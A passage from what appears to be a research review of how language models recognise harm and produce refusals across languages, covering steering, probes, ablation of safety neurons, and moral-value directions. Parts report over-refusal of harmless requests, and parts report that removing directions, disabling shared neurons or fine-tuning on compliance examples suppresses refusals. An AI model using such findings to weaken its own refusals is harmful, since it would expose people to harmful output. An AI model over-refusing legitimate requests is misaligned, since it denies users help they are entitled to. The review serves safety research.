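Many harmful requests still got an answer after steering, for different reasons in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94 percent of these requests harmless, so a better classifier might fix nearly all of the failures. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68 percent of them harmful, but the model answered those even with the direction added. Llama's failures were split about equally between requests the classifier missed and requests the model answered despite the added direction.

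In the hardest case, Qwen in Amharic, the classifier flagged 84 percent of the harmful requests, but Qwen refused only 32 percent of them after steering. A misplaced threshold can't explain the difference, because the researchers had already bypassed the model's own threshold. They chose the steering strength using scores in high-resource languages and didn't tune it for Amharic, so stronger steering might have worked. It's also possible that Qwen can't reliably produce a refusal in Amharic, however strong the signal.

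Refusal can depend on the model's persona as well as the harmfulness signal. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes a direction between a model's usual assistant persona and other personas. Activations lay further towards the assistant end in high-resource languages. Across nine languages, shifting activations towards that end cut the rate of useful help with harmful requests from 51 to 23 percent. A weaker assistant persona in Amharic could therefore lead to fewer refusals even if the model's activations represent the request as harmful.

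### How reliable are the refusal rates?

Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of GPT-4o-mini's labels on answers in the six low-resource languages. The annotators read machine translations and agreed with 92.5 percent of the labels. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had labeled the answer a refusal and the annotators had not. The true refusal rate in these languages is therefore probably a little lower than the reported one, both with and without steering. The audit didn't cover high-resource languages, so it can't show whether correcting the labels would change the gap between tiers.

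Changing the judge can change the rates much more in other languages. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Llama refused 50.5 percent of harmful requests in Korean. When the researchers relabelled the same answers with PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier, the rate rose by 45 points. Wang and colleagues, who used WildGuard on translated answers, had found about 71 percent. The collapse in low-resource languages seems to depend less on the judge. Relabelling with Qwen3Guard, a classifier that supports four of the six languages, changed their refusal rates on harmful requests by less than four points on average in each model.

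However, an answer that does not refuse may still be useless. Under the judge's instructions, a garbled or irrelevant answer counts as a non-refusal unless it clearly declines. Native speakers who read outputs for Oppong and colleagues found severe corruption of the Amharic script in Qwen2.5's answers. Some of Qwen's apparent failures to refuse in Amharic may therefore be gibberish, and steering the model towards refusal would not necessarily make its answers coherent.

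### LoDNA and the English signal

Oppong and colleagues built LoDNA to avoid depending on machine-translated requests. They translated Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a responsible model should decline, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected Google Translate's output to produce a literal version of each question, then rewrote it as people in their community would phrase it. The localised version of one Swahili question about opening a fake bank account only replaces *bandia* with the colloquial *feki*, but other rewrites change more of the sentence.

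The team computed a difference in means for English and for each African language at layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and used the English one as the refusal direction. With $r_{en}$ as the difference in means for English and $r_\ell$ as the one for language $\ell$, they defined the retained component as

$$\frac{r_{en} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}} \times 100$$

The retained component is the gap between harmful and harmless prompts in another language, measured along the English direction, as a percentage of the gap in English. Unlike cosine similarity, it takes length into account. In the earlier example, where the difference in means was (3, 4) in English and (0.3, 0.4) in another language, the cosine similarity is 1 but the retained component is 10 percent.

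In 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, the retained component was below 10 percent for both literal and localised prompts. In six of those 11, it was negative for literal prompts, so harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. The remaining combination, Swahili in Llama, retained 27 percent of the English signal with literal prompts and 28 percent with localised ones. Its cosine similarity with English was 0.46.

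Dividing the retained component by the cosine similarity gives the length of each language's difference in means relative to the English one. For literal prompts, the ratio is between 28 and 60 percent. The models therefore separated the two sets of prompts in every language, but mostly along directions with little similarity to the English one.

The difference-in-means vectors for literal and localised prompts were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that models represent the concepts but don't route them to safety mechanisms, which is close to Aziz and colleagues' conclusion. The inference is weak because the paired prompts ask for the same thing and the researchers subtracted the same harmless average from both, so the vectors would be similar even if the model did not represent harm in that language.

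The paper's measure of behaviour is also stricter than a judge's verdict. It adds up the probabilities that a model will produce any of a list of standard refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili *Samahani*, and doesn't count refusals in any other wording. The total averaged about 1 percent. In one of the paper's examples, Llama responds to the request about the fake bank account with a Swahili sentence meaning it is unable to open one.

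### A low cosine similarity with a high AUC

An AUC above 0.85 and a cosine similarity near zero can both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose that the first entry of an activation is the score along the English direction and the second is something unrelated. In some other language, harmless prompts average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (0.2, 5). The difference in means is (0.2, 5), and its cosine similarity with the English direction is

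$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.04$$

Now suppose that the scores of each group follow a bell curve along the English direction with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.05. For two bell curves with equal spread $\sigma$ and a gap $\delta$ between their averages, the AUC is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. Here it is $\Phi(2.83)$, or 0.998. The two groups hardly overlap along the English direction, although nearly all of the difference between them lies elsewhere. Changing the 5 to 50 would lower the cosine similarity to 0.004 without affecting the AUC at all.

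With the same numbers, the model would also fail to refuse harmful prompts in the other language. If harmful English prompts average 5 and the model's refusal threshold is halfway, at 2.5, practically no harmful prompt in the other language reaches it. A classifier with its threshold at 0.1 would sort nearly all of them correctly.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured a milder case in English, computing two harm directions from the same layer in each of four small models. One used the last token of the prompt, and the other used the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens. The directions were about 73 degrees apart (cosine similarity of about 0.3), yet each separated the activations used for the other with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99.

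The invented example depends on a very narrow spread, though. If the spread were 1 instead of 0.05, the AUC would fall to 0.56. If English had a gap of 5, and English and the other language both had a spread of 1, retaining 27 percent of the English gap, as Swahili does in Llama, would give an AUC of about 0.83. Retaining 5 percent would give 0.57. Reaching 0.85 would take about 29 percent, or 15 percent if the English gap were 10. The spread can't be worked out from either paper's averages, so researchers would have to measure it to tell whether a retained component of 5 percent gives a useless signal or only a faint one.

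### Where the two studies overlap

Both studies tested Swahili and Amharic in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The refusal rates below come from Aziz and colleagues, and the comparisons with English come from Oppong and colleagues.

| | Swahili, Llama | Swahili, Qwen | Amharic, Llama | Amharic, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 38.6% | 22.9% | 9.8% | 4.4% |
| The same after calibrated steering | 53.7% | 56.6% | 32.3% | 32.2% |
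| Cosine similarity with English, literal prompts | 0.46 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| English signal retained, literal prompts | 27.3% | −1.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| English signal retained, localised prompts | 27.7% | −2.3% | −7.6% | 0.5% |

The two papers' results agree for Swahili in Llama, which has the highest refusal rate without steering and by far the strongest English signal of the four combinations.

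The difference between cosine similarity and AUC can't reconcile the papers on the other three. It can explain a small positive retained component, such as the 0.5 percent for localised Amharic prompts in Qwen, but a negative one means that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones. If the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal spread, the AUC is then below 0.5. It could be higher only if the distributions were lopsided, for example because a few extreme prompts distort the averages. An AUC well above chance for the same languages and models must therefore come from some other difference between the studies.

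The choice of layer is an unlikely cause in Qwen, because Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16. It could matter in Llama, where the two teams used layers 10 and 16. Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik showed that similarity to English can peak at different depths in different languages.

Oppong and colleagues also differed in using an English-only direction. A direction averaged over ten languages should be less specific to English, and Aziz and colleagues found that removing their pooled direction suppressed refusals better than removing the English one in Qwen and Gemma. The two worked equally well in Llama, so pooling is a poor explanation for the negative result in Amharic. The language of origin had only a small effect for the persona direction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* found that models gave harmful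 help only 2.1 percentage points more often when steered away from the assistant end with a direction from the input language than with the English direction.

The most likely cause is the choice of harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless instructions in every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from unrelated collections: one for English, a set of parallel English and Twi texts for Twi, and collections of multilingual instructions for the other three languages. Each difference in means therefore reflects harmfulness along with any other differences between the harmful and harmless collections. If English harmless prompts are short questions and Amharic ones are long instructions, the two directions could diverge even if the model represented harm identically in both languages.

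This can't be the whole explanation either. The same Swahili prompts gave a cosine similarity of 0.46 in Llama, −0.02 in Qwen and −0.15 in Mistral, so the models must differ in how they represent Swahili. The harmless Hausa prompts came from the same collection as the Swahili ones, but Hausa's cosine similarity with English in Llama was −0.03, so the collection alone doesn't explain why Swahili's was so high. Native speakers also found that Llama handled unsafe Swahili prompts comparatively well.

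### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Using the same prompts in every language creates the opposite risk, because stylistic differences between PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless requests could help separate them in Swahili as well as in English. Llorente-Saguer found that the harmful requests in AdvBench, one of the safety tests PolyRefuse draws on, all end with a full stop, while the everyday instructions in Alpaca mostly don't. He removed the punctuation because it would have separated the two sets almost perfectly.

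Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested whether harm remains readable without such cues. They trained probes on English activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B and applied them to nine other languages. In the easy condition, the probes had to separate AdvBench requests from everyday instructions. In the hard condition they used XSTest, a collection that contrasts unsafe requests with safe ones in similar wording. Prompt length alone separated the easy sets with an AUC of 0.69, but the hard sets with only 0.53. The results for English and five of the other languages were as follows:

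| AUC | English | French | Hindi | Swahili | Telugu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, easy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.977 |
| Qwen, hard | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.786 | 0.791 | 0.561 |
| Aya, easy | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.977 | 0.912 |
| Aya, hard | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.767 | 0.804 | 0.547 |

The easy condition reproduces the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues reported. In the hard condition, the AUC for French hardly changes, while the AUC for Amharic falls nearly to chance. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages, and that resetting the threshold can work even when the signal is weak.

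The prompts were translated back into English to try to rule out poor translation. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about equally well on this test, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. The test may miss errors in safe XSTest prompts that depend on an English double meaning, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A word-for-word translation could turn this into a question about actual killing and still translate back perfectly.

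Tokenization may explain part of the drop. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, which could weaken the signal by the end of the prompt. But Qwen uses about as many tokens for Hindi as for Amharic, and the drop is far smaller in Hindi. Nine languages were too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of resource level.

The hard condition used a new probe, trained on XSTest and read at a later layer, so it didn't test whether the direction from Aziz and colleagues fails on prompts that merely sound dangerous. The description of the data also confusingly calls XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts "safe requests". This is probably a mistake, since other papers that use XSTest count only the remaining 250 prompts as harmless.

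Distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones about the same dangerous topic is difficult in English too. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained harm directions on the usual easy data in five models and tested them on pairs of such requests. The AUC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86. At the original thresholds, the directions caught at least 94 percent of the harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate ones. New classifiers trained on such pairs in three of the models could tell the two apart, so those models did represent the distinction, even though the original directions didn't capture it.

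This supports a narrower claim than Aziz and colleagues make. Activations in most low-resource languages contain a signal that separates blatantly harmful requests from everyday ones, and it lies partly along a direction that affects refusal. It is much less certain that the signal separates a harmful Amharic request from a harmless one about the same subject. A fix that relies on it could make models refuse more harmful requests, but also a nurse's question about overdoses.

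### Experiments that could decide

A fair comparison would use the same set of prompts for every measurement. For each harmful question in LoDNA, native speakers could write a harmless one on the same subject and in a similar form, with English versions of both. Researchers could then measure the gap, the spread, the AUC and the cosine similarity at every layer of Llama and Qwen. If the negative values for Amharic disappeared, the choice of harmless prompts probably caused them. If they remained, they would weaken the claim that Amharic shares the high-resource direction.

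Even if the AUC along the English direction were low, the model might still represent harm in some other way. Training a probe on Amharic prompts and testing it on new Amharic pairs could settle this. If the Amharic probe worked and the English direction didn't, the model would have a representation of harm that it doesn't share with English. If both failed, the model would probably lack a usable one.

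Steering can test whether the model itself uses the information. Balani and Panda propose adding the English direction to low-resource prompts to see whether this restores the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. But adding the same vector to every prompt raises all the scores along that direction equally and leaves their order unchanged, so it can't restore the separation when measured along the same direction at the same layer. The effect has to be measured in the model's answers instead.

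Researchers could add the refusal direction at gradually increasing strengths to the model's activations on matched harmful and harmless Amharic prompts, without using a classifier to decide which prompts receive it. If the activations already represent the harm, but too weakly to trigger refusal, the model should start refusing harmful prompts at a lower strength than harmless ones. If they don't represent it, refusals should start at about the same strength for both. Native speakers would need to read the answers, because counting refusals alone wouldn't show whether a model that doesn't refuse is helping with a crime or has stopped writing Amharic.

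## Tracing the components that turn recognised harm into a refusal

If a model represents a Hindi request as harmful but answers it anyway, the failure must occur between the representation and the answer. To find out where, researchers have to separate the signal for harm from the signal for refusal and follow both through the model. Zhao and colleagues separated the two in English. Later work on multilingual models suggests that a model's recognition of harm is shared across languages but that how it acts on that recognition differs between them, although the evidence for the shared recognition is much stronger.

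### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues studied chat versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed marker tokens that follow it. Refusal depends heavily on these markers. Without them, Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96 to 59 percent, and the other two models' rates fell by 15 to 17 points.

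The researchers computed the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average the model's mistakes resembled more, using the score

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

where $h$ is an activation and each $\mu$ is an average. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly had positive scores, and harmless requests that it refused mostly had negative ones. The activations there were grouped by harm, whatever the model did next. At the last marker the signs were reversed, so the activations were grouped by whether the model refused.

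The difference in means at the last token of the request gave a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the last marker gave a refusal direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make Llama-3 refuse nearly all of them, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, the researchers used a task in which recognising harm would not lead to a refusal. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the model answer "No",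 but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

This is better evidence than the grouping of activations, which could partly reflect punctuation. Many of the requests came from AdvBench and Alpaca, which differ in their final punctuation, and that difference would matter most at the last token of the request. But a direction that only encoded punctuation would hardly change the model's answer to a question about harm.

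Recognition can also persist when refusal breaks down. Zhao and colleagues trained the models further on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harm signal at the end of those requests hardly changed. Similarly, Aziz and colleagues found across 23 languages that harm stayed readable in many cases where the models did not refuse.

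The refusal directions for different kinds of harm were also more alike than the harmfulness directions. In Qwen2, for example, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. Most multilingual studies read activations at the markers, so the similarity they find between languages may reflect how models represent refusal more than how they represent harm.

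Zhao and colleagues present their results as proof that the two signals can be separated, not as a full account of how models represent them. They worked in English and did not trace which components connect one signal to the other.

### Shared recognition in Sarvam-30B

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Ramakrishna Kompella and Aadit Mahajan trace this connection in Sarvam-30B, an open model that covers English and the major Indian languages and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model with 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. All but the first layer contain 128 small networks, called experts, in place of a single MLP. In each of these layers, a router sends each token to six experts and combines their outputs.

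The researchers used 100 harmful requests, each with a matching harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The matching makes it harder to separate the two sets by topic or style, which was too easy in many earlier comparisons.

They first trained probes to identify a prompt's language from its activations. Accuracy was 99.6 percent at layer 1, fell to 40 percent at layer 11, and rose again to 96 percent at layer 18. Random guessing among the six languages would be right 17 percent of the time, so the middle layers still carried some information about the language, but far less than the earlier and later layers.

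Harm directions were also very similar in the middle of the model. At layer 11, their cosine similarity was 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. However, the difference in means had a length of 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the other languages. Along the English direction, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts in the Indian languages was therefore roughly 53 to 60 percent of the English gap. Oppong and colleagues found less than 10 percent in nearly all their combinations of African languages and models. Sarvam's developers built the model for Indian languages, so it is a better test of sharing among languages a model knows well than among those it barely knows.

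### A refusal written in the last layers

Kompella and Mahajan then compared activations at the point in the output where the model commits to refusing or complying. They subtracted the average activation for compliant answers from the average for refusals. At every layer, this difference was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in the overall comparison. Its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. They conclude that the model detects harm in its middle layers and writes the refusal in much later layers, along a different direction.

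The geometry alone is weak evidence for this. The harm direction comes from the input and the refusal difference from the output. Directions read in different places can diverge while carrying the same information, as Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions did. The growth in length is also hard to interpret, because activations often get larger as layers add to them, and those in Sarvam's last layer are unusually large.

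Adding the refusal difference to the activations didn't reliably make Sarvam refuse, either. It worked in at most one of five attempts, so the difference is not a refusal direction in the sense used for other studies. It describes how activations differ when Sarvam refuses, but it may be a consequence of the decision to refuse rather than its cause.

Steering with the harm direction worked much better, provided that the researchers sustained it. When they added the direction at layer 10 in a single pass, the logit lens showed refusal words becoming more likely at that layer, but the effect had disappeared by the final layer. This is a harsh test, since the output probability of a refusal word at that token was below one in 10¹⁶ with or without steering.

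The researchers then added the harm direction at every step of generation. This restored refusal in 65 percent of the cases in which Sarvam had answered a harmful request in an Indian language, compared with about 13 percent for a random direction of the same length. Adding the harm direction made the model refuse only 4 percent of harmless requests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 65 percent figure runs from 50 to 78 percent, which implies a sample of fewer than 50 cases.

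The effect of steering also depended on the layer. In a separate comparison, steering restored refusal in 93 percent of cases at layer 8, 80 percent at layer 10, 47 percent at layer 12 and 29 percent at layer 14. The model may therefore settle on refusing or complying around layers 11 and 12, after which more evidence of harm has less effect. The exact figures are uncertain, because the main experiment gave 65 percent for layer 10.

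To find out which components produce the refusal itself, Kompella and Mahajan used gradients to estimate how much each one raised or lowered the score of a refusal word. In the last layer, the experts raised it by 9.5 and attention lowered it by 8.9. The other layers contributed little.

Weakening the attention step was more effective than strengthening the experts. Halving the attention step's output in the last layer restored refusal in 54 percent of cases, and the model refused only one of 35 harmless requests. This change raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 9 percent. Doubling the experts' output more than doubled perplexity and mostly produced degraded text, although the researchers tried this on only six cases.

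They describe the attention step as a brake on refusal, but cutting its output to a quarter restored refusal in only 37 percent of cases and nearly doubled perplexity. If the step only suppressed refusal, weakening it further should produce more refusals. It probably also has other functions that the model needs, so weakening it too far damages the answers.

### Do different languages use different experts?

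The main evidence for the claim that refusal is language-specific comes from the experts. For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most strongly correlated with harm. They measured the overlap between lists as Brinkmann and colleagues had done for grammatical features. Two lists with six experts in common contain 14 different experts, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. The average overlap between English and the Indian languages was 0.43 at layer 11 and 0.03 at layer 18, about what two random lists would give (0.04). They propose that the model passes a shared harm signal to nearly separate sets of experts for each language, which could explain why it refuses in one language and not in another.

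However, experts diverge in a similar way on text unrelated to harm. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, gave four models the same ordinary passages in English and 12 other languages. Routing for the other languages was most similar to English routing in the middle layers and least similar in the first and last. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B and appeared for only a few languages in OLMoE, whose training text was English. The better a model understood the passages in a language, the closer its middle-layer routing was to English. For Bambara, a West African language that the models hardly understood, routing differed from English throughout the layers.

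Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested what these experts do by preventing the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B from choosing experts that served mainly one language. Blocking the Swahili experts in the late layers reduced the model's accuracy on Swahili maths problems from 55 to 20 percent, while blocking those in the middle layers reduced it only to 48 percent. Blocking late-layer experts also made the model mix languages in its answers. Many of the late experts therefore seem to help the model write in a particular language, whatever the topic.

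This offers a simpler explanation for the falling overlap in Sarvam. The last layers may use different experts for Hindi and English because the output words differ, not because the two languages have separate refusal mechanisms.

Kompella and Mahajan partly answer this. Experts whose use reflected the category of harm still had an overlap of 0.12 in the last layer, about three times the chance level, so not every signal became language-specific. But that means the lists share only about two of their ten experts. And if the use of late experts hardly depends on harm, the lists of harm-related experts will be mostly noise and overlap only by chance. A better control would track experts for something unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt is a question, and test whether their overlap falls as far.

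Routing may also be a poor guide to refusal. *RARE* (2026) found that routing differed much less between refusals and compliant answers to the same harmful request than between different requests. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that greater use of an expert for harmful prompts did not reliably predict whether it would yield an effective steering direction.

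When the researchers gave Sarvam prompts in Indian languages, 90 to 95 percent of the characters in its written reasoning were from the basic set used to write English. If Sarvam reasons about a Hindi request largely in English before it answers, much of the processing that leads to a refusal may take place on English text. Differences between experts on the Hindi prompt would then be weak evidence of how the model decides whether to refuse.

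### What carried over to Qwen3-30B-A3B

Kompella and Mahajan repeated some of their experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28 percent of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7 percent in English. The overlap of harm-related experts again peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance in the final layers. Experts in the last layer again raised the score of a refusal word, and attention in an earlier layer lowered it by the same amount.

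The interventions carried over less well to Qwen. Strengthening the experts increased the refusal rate by 24 percentage points, to 59 percent, but stronger settings made the output incoherent. The researchers regard the near-perpendicular directions as particular to Sarvam. They used a version of Qwen that does not write out its reasoning, so they could not test whether refusal builds up during generation, as it seems to in Sarvam.

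The study therefore describes only one model in depth. Its refusal rates also depend on how another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the answers. The judge agreed with a simple search for refusal phrases in 38 of 39 cases, but the study included no large-scale human check of the labels.

### Pathways shared with English

*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from refusals and works backwards to the neurons that help produce them. It studies Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, none of which is a mixture-of-experts model, and compares English with nine other languages, including Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Nepali.

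For each language, the researchers paired 802 harmful prompts with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts with normal answers. They used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to these responses. In every layer, they selected the 3 percent of neurons that contributed most to refusals and excluded any that were also in the top 3 percent for normal answers.

They then linked pairs of the remaining neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful prompts, and more so than on ordinary ones. They also linked a pair if resetting the first neuron to its average activation on ordinary prompts changed the second more than resetting a random neuron did. The researchers call the linked neurons a safety pathway, and the part that a language has in common with English is its shared pathway.

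The shared pathways are only a small subset of each language's safety pathways. An earlier paper, *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), counted individual neurons in the attention steps of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and found that fewer than 0.3 percent were safety neurons shared between English and another language.

Disabling the shared pathways made the models give many more harmful answers in languages other than English, while disabling the same number of random neurons made little difference. The models were also safer in languages that shared more of their pathways with English. This is less informative, because a model that has learned to refuse well in a language should have more neurons that contribute to refusals in that language.

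It is unclear how much refusal depends on the shared part. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the shared pathways had a larger effect than disabling the complete pathways that contain them. Miao and colleagues emphasise how much damage disabling such a small subset can do, but it is odd that disabling more neurons had less effect. The other neurons might work against refusal, as attention seems to in Sarvam's last layer, or the measurements might be unstable. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that disabling the shared neurons did much less damage than disabling all the safety neurons. In Llama, disabling the shared neurons raised the rate of harmful answers on one test by about 6 points, compared with 37 for disabling all the safety neurons.

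### Training the pathways

Miao and colleagues also used the pathways to make the models safer. They trained only the parameters tied to the English pathways, less than 1 percent of the total, on harmful requests and suitable refusals in English and in translation. In Llama, the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench-x, a translated version of AdvBench, fell from 49 to 1 percent in Swahili and from 40 to 2 percent in Bengali. Scores on tests of maths and general knowledge hardly changed.

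Training on refusals should make a model refuse more often whichever parameters change, so this success doesn't by itself show that the pathways matter. The best check is to apply the same training elsewhere in the model and compare the results. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on MultiJail, another multilingual safety test. LoRA is a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, here slightly more than 1 percent of the total.

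| | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 28.1% | 31.9% |
| Random pathways of the same size | 9.6% | 26.9% | 9.0% |
| Safety pathways | 2.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| LoRA | 2.5% | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| All parameters | 8.7% | 24.5% | 8.9% |

In Llama, training random pathways achieved about 85 percent of the reduction achieved by training the safety pathways, so most of the improvement came from the training data. Random pathways did far worse in Gemma and Qwen, but in Gemma, LoRA worked just as well as training the safety pathways and doesn't require locating them. Training the safety pathways clearly outperformed every alternative only in Qwen, and the Qwen figures are inconsistent. The rate before training is 28 percent in this comparison and 15 percent in another of the paper's comparisons, while the rate after training is 8.3 percent in both.

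The training also helped in languages it left out. The researchers trained Gemma five more times, each time omitting one language and then testing the model in it. Harmful answers on MultiJail fell from 10.1 to 3.9 percent on average, although in Bengali they fell only from 13.0 to 7.3 percent. This is good evidence that what a model learns about refusing in some languages carries over to others. It is less certain that this happens through the shared pathways, because the experiment had no comparison with random pathways.

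Making a model refuse more can also make it refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, refusals of harmless requests fell slightly in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6 to 5.6 percent in Qwen.

GPT-4o labelled the answers as harmful or not, and its reliability probably varied by language. Its labels matched those of Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, for 97 percent of English answers but only 65 percent of Swahili and 66 percent of Nepali ones. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the large drops in harmful answers, but they could explain smaller differences between training methods in Swahili and Nepali.

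### Separate mechanisms or a weaker signal?

Sarvam's closely aligned harm directions, together with the steering results, are good evidence that the model recognises harm in a similar way across the languages it was built for. This evidence does not extend to every language. Ivanova found that Qwen2.5-14B separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly in Bashkir and Tajik, so it may fail to recognise some of the harm in those languages.

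The evidence that each language has its own way of refusing once the model has recognised harm is weaker. Miao and colleagues selected neurons for their contribution to refusals, disabled them, and found that some mattered in both English and other languages. At least some of the components that produce refusals therefore seem to be shared across languages, unless the disabled neurons mainly help to recognise harm.

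Sarvam's own results also allow a simpler explanation, in which the languages share both recognition and refusal but the harm signal is weaker outside English. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts was a third to two-fifths smaller in the Indian languages than in English. Strengthening the signal restored most of the missing refusals, so the later layers could usually turn it into a refusal in those languages. Aziz and colleagues' steering results in Qwen2.5-7B also fit this explanation.

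The two explanations predict different refusal rates for requests with equally strong harm signals. Researchers could select English and Hindi requests with the same harmfulness score at layer 11 of Sarvam and compare how often the model refuses them. If the signal's strength is the whole problem, the rates should be about equal. If Sarvam still refuses less often in Hindi, the problem must lie in something the score does not capture, and it would be reasonable to examine the late experts. Testing these experts by replacing them would be difficult, though, because Bandarkar and colleagues found that changing the routing outside the middle layers only made their models perform worse.

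## Directions for moral and value concepts in several languages

Researchers have compared moral concepts across languages much less often than refusal. The main multilingual study appeared in 2024 and used models that newer ones have since replaced. Two studies from 2026 look at moral concepts in more detail, but in English. Few if any studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to have extracted directions for moral or cultural values in several languages.

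Moral concepts are also harder to study than refusal. Refusal is a single act that developers train on purpose, and a model either declines or doesn't. A model learns about fairness or loyalty from many kinds of text, and these concepts can affect a verdict, a rating, a piece of advice or the choice of a word. People also disagree about them. If a model's refusal directions differ between English and Thai, its safety training may have carried over badly, but if its directions for respect towards elders differ, it may have correctly learned that English and Thai speakers expect different things.

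### Seven value concepts in 16 languages

In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) looked for directions for commonsense morality, deontology (the ethics of duties), utilitarianism (the ethics of maximising well-being), fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They used Google Translate to translate English examples from existing datasets into 15 other languages, including French, Chinese, Swahili and Chichewa.

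The examples for each concept are pairs of contrasting texts. In one commonsense morality pair, the narrator exposes the truth about an employee who spreads fake news in one text and covers it up in the other. In a deontology pair, a bus driver concludes in one text that he should drive safely and in the other that he needn't pick up passengers when he is running late. Some of the labels are broader than the examples. The utilitarian pairs only contrast a more pleasant event with a less pleasant one, such as getting free milkshakes and buying one. The fairness pairs contrast a sentence that goes against a stereotype with one that fits it.

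For each concept and language, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector by subtracting the average last-token activation for the bad texts from the average for the good ones. They tested each vector on new pairs from the same dataset by counting how often the good text scored higher than the bad one. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, and this measure, like AUC, needs no cut-off.

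The study tested three families of models with different training data. The chat versions of Llama-2 (7 to 70 billion parameters) were trained mostly on English, and the first Qwen chat models (1.8 to 14 billion) mostly on English and Chinese. BLOOMZ (0.6 to 7 billion) is a version of BLOOM further trained to follow instructions. BLOOM's training text was 30 percent English and 40 percent Chinese, French and Spanish combined.

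Accuracy, averaged over the seven concepts, was at least 65 percent in every language a model was trained on. Larger models were more accurate, and the largest BLOOMZ model exceeded 81 percent in 10 of its 12 languages. The middle layers separated the pairs best.

### Harmfulness is much easier than morality

The average hides large differences between concepts. The table shows the accuracy of the largest BLOOMZ model. Its training languages did not include Japanese or Finnish.

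| | English | Spanish | Japanese | Finnish | All 16 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 91.7% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 56.5% | 80.0% |
| Deontology | 91.5% | 92.0% | 74.4% | 64.1% | 82.1% |
| Utilitarianism | 76.9% | 74.7% | 66.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Fairness | 75.9% | 74.8% | 67.8% | 57.2% | 70.0% |
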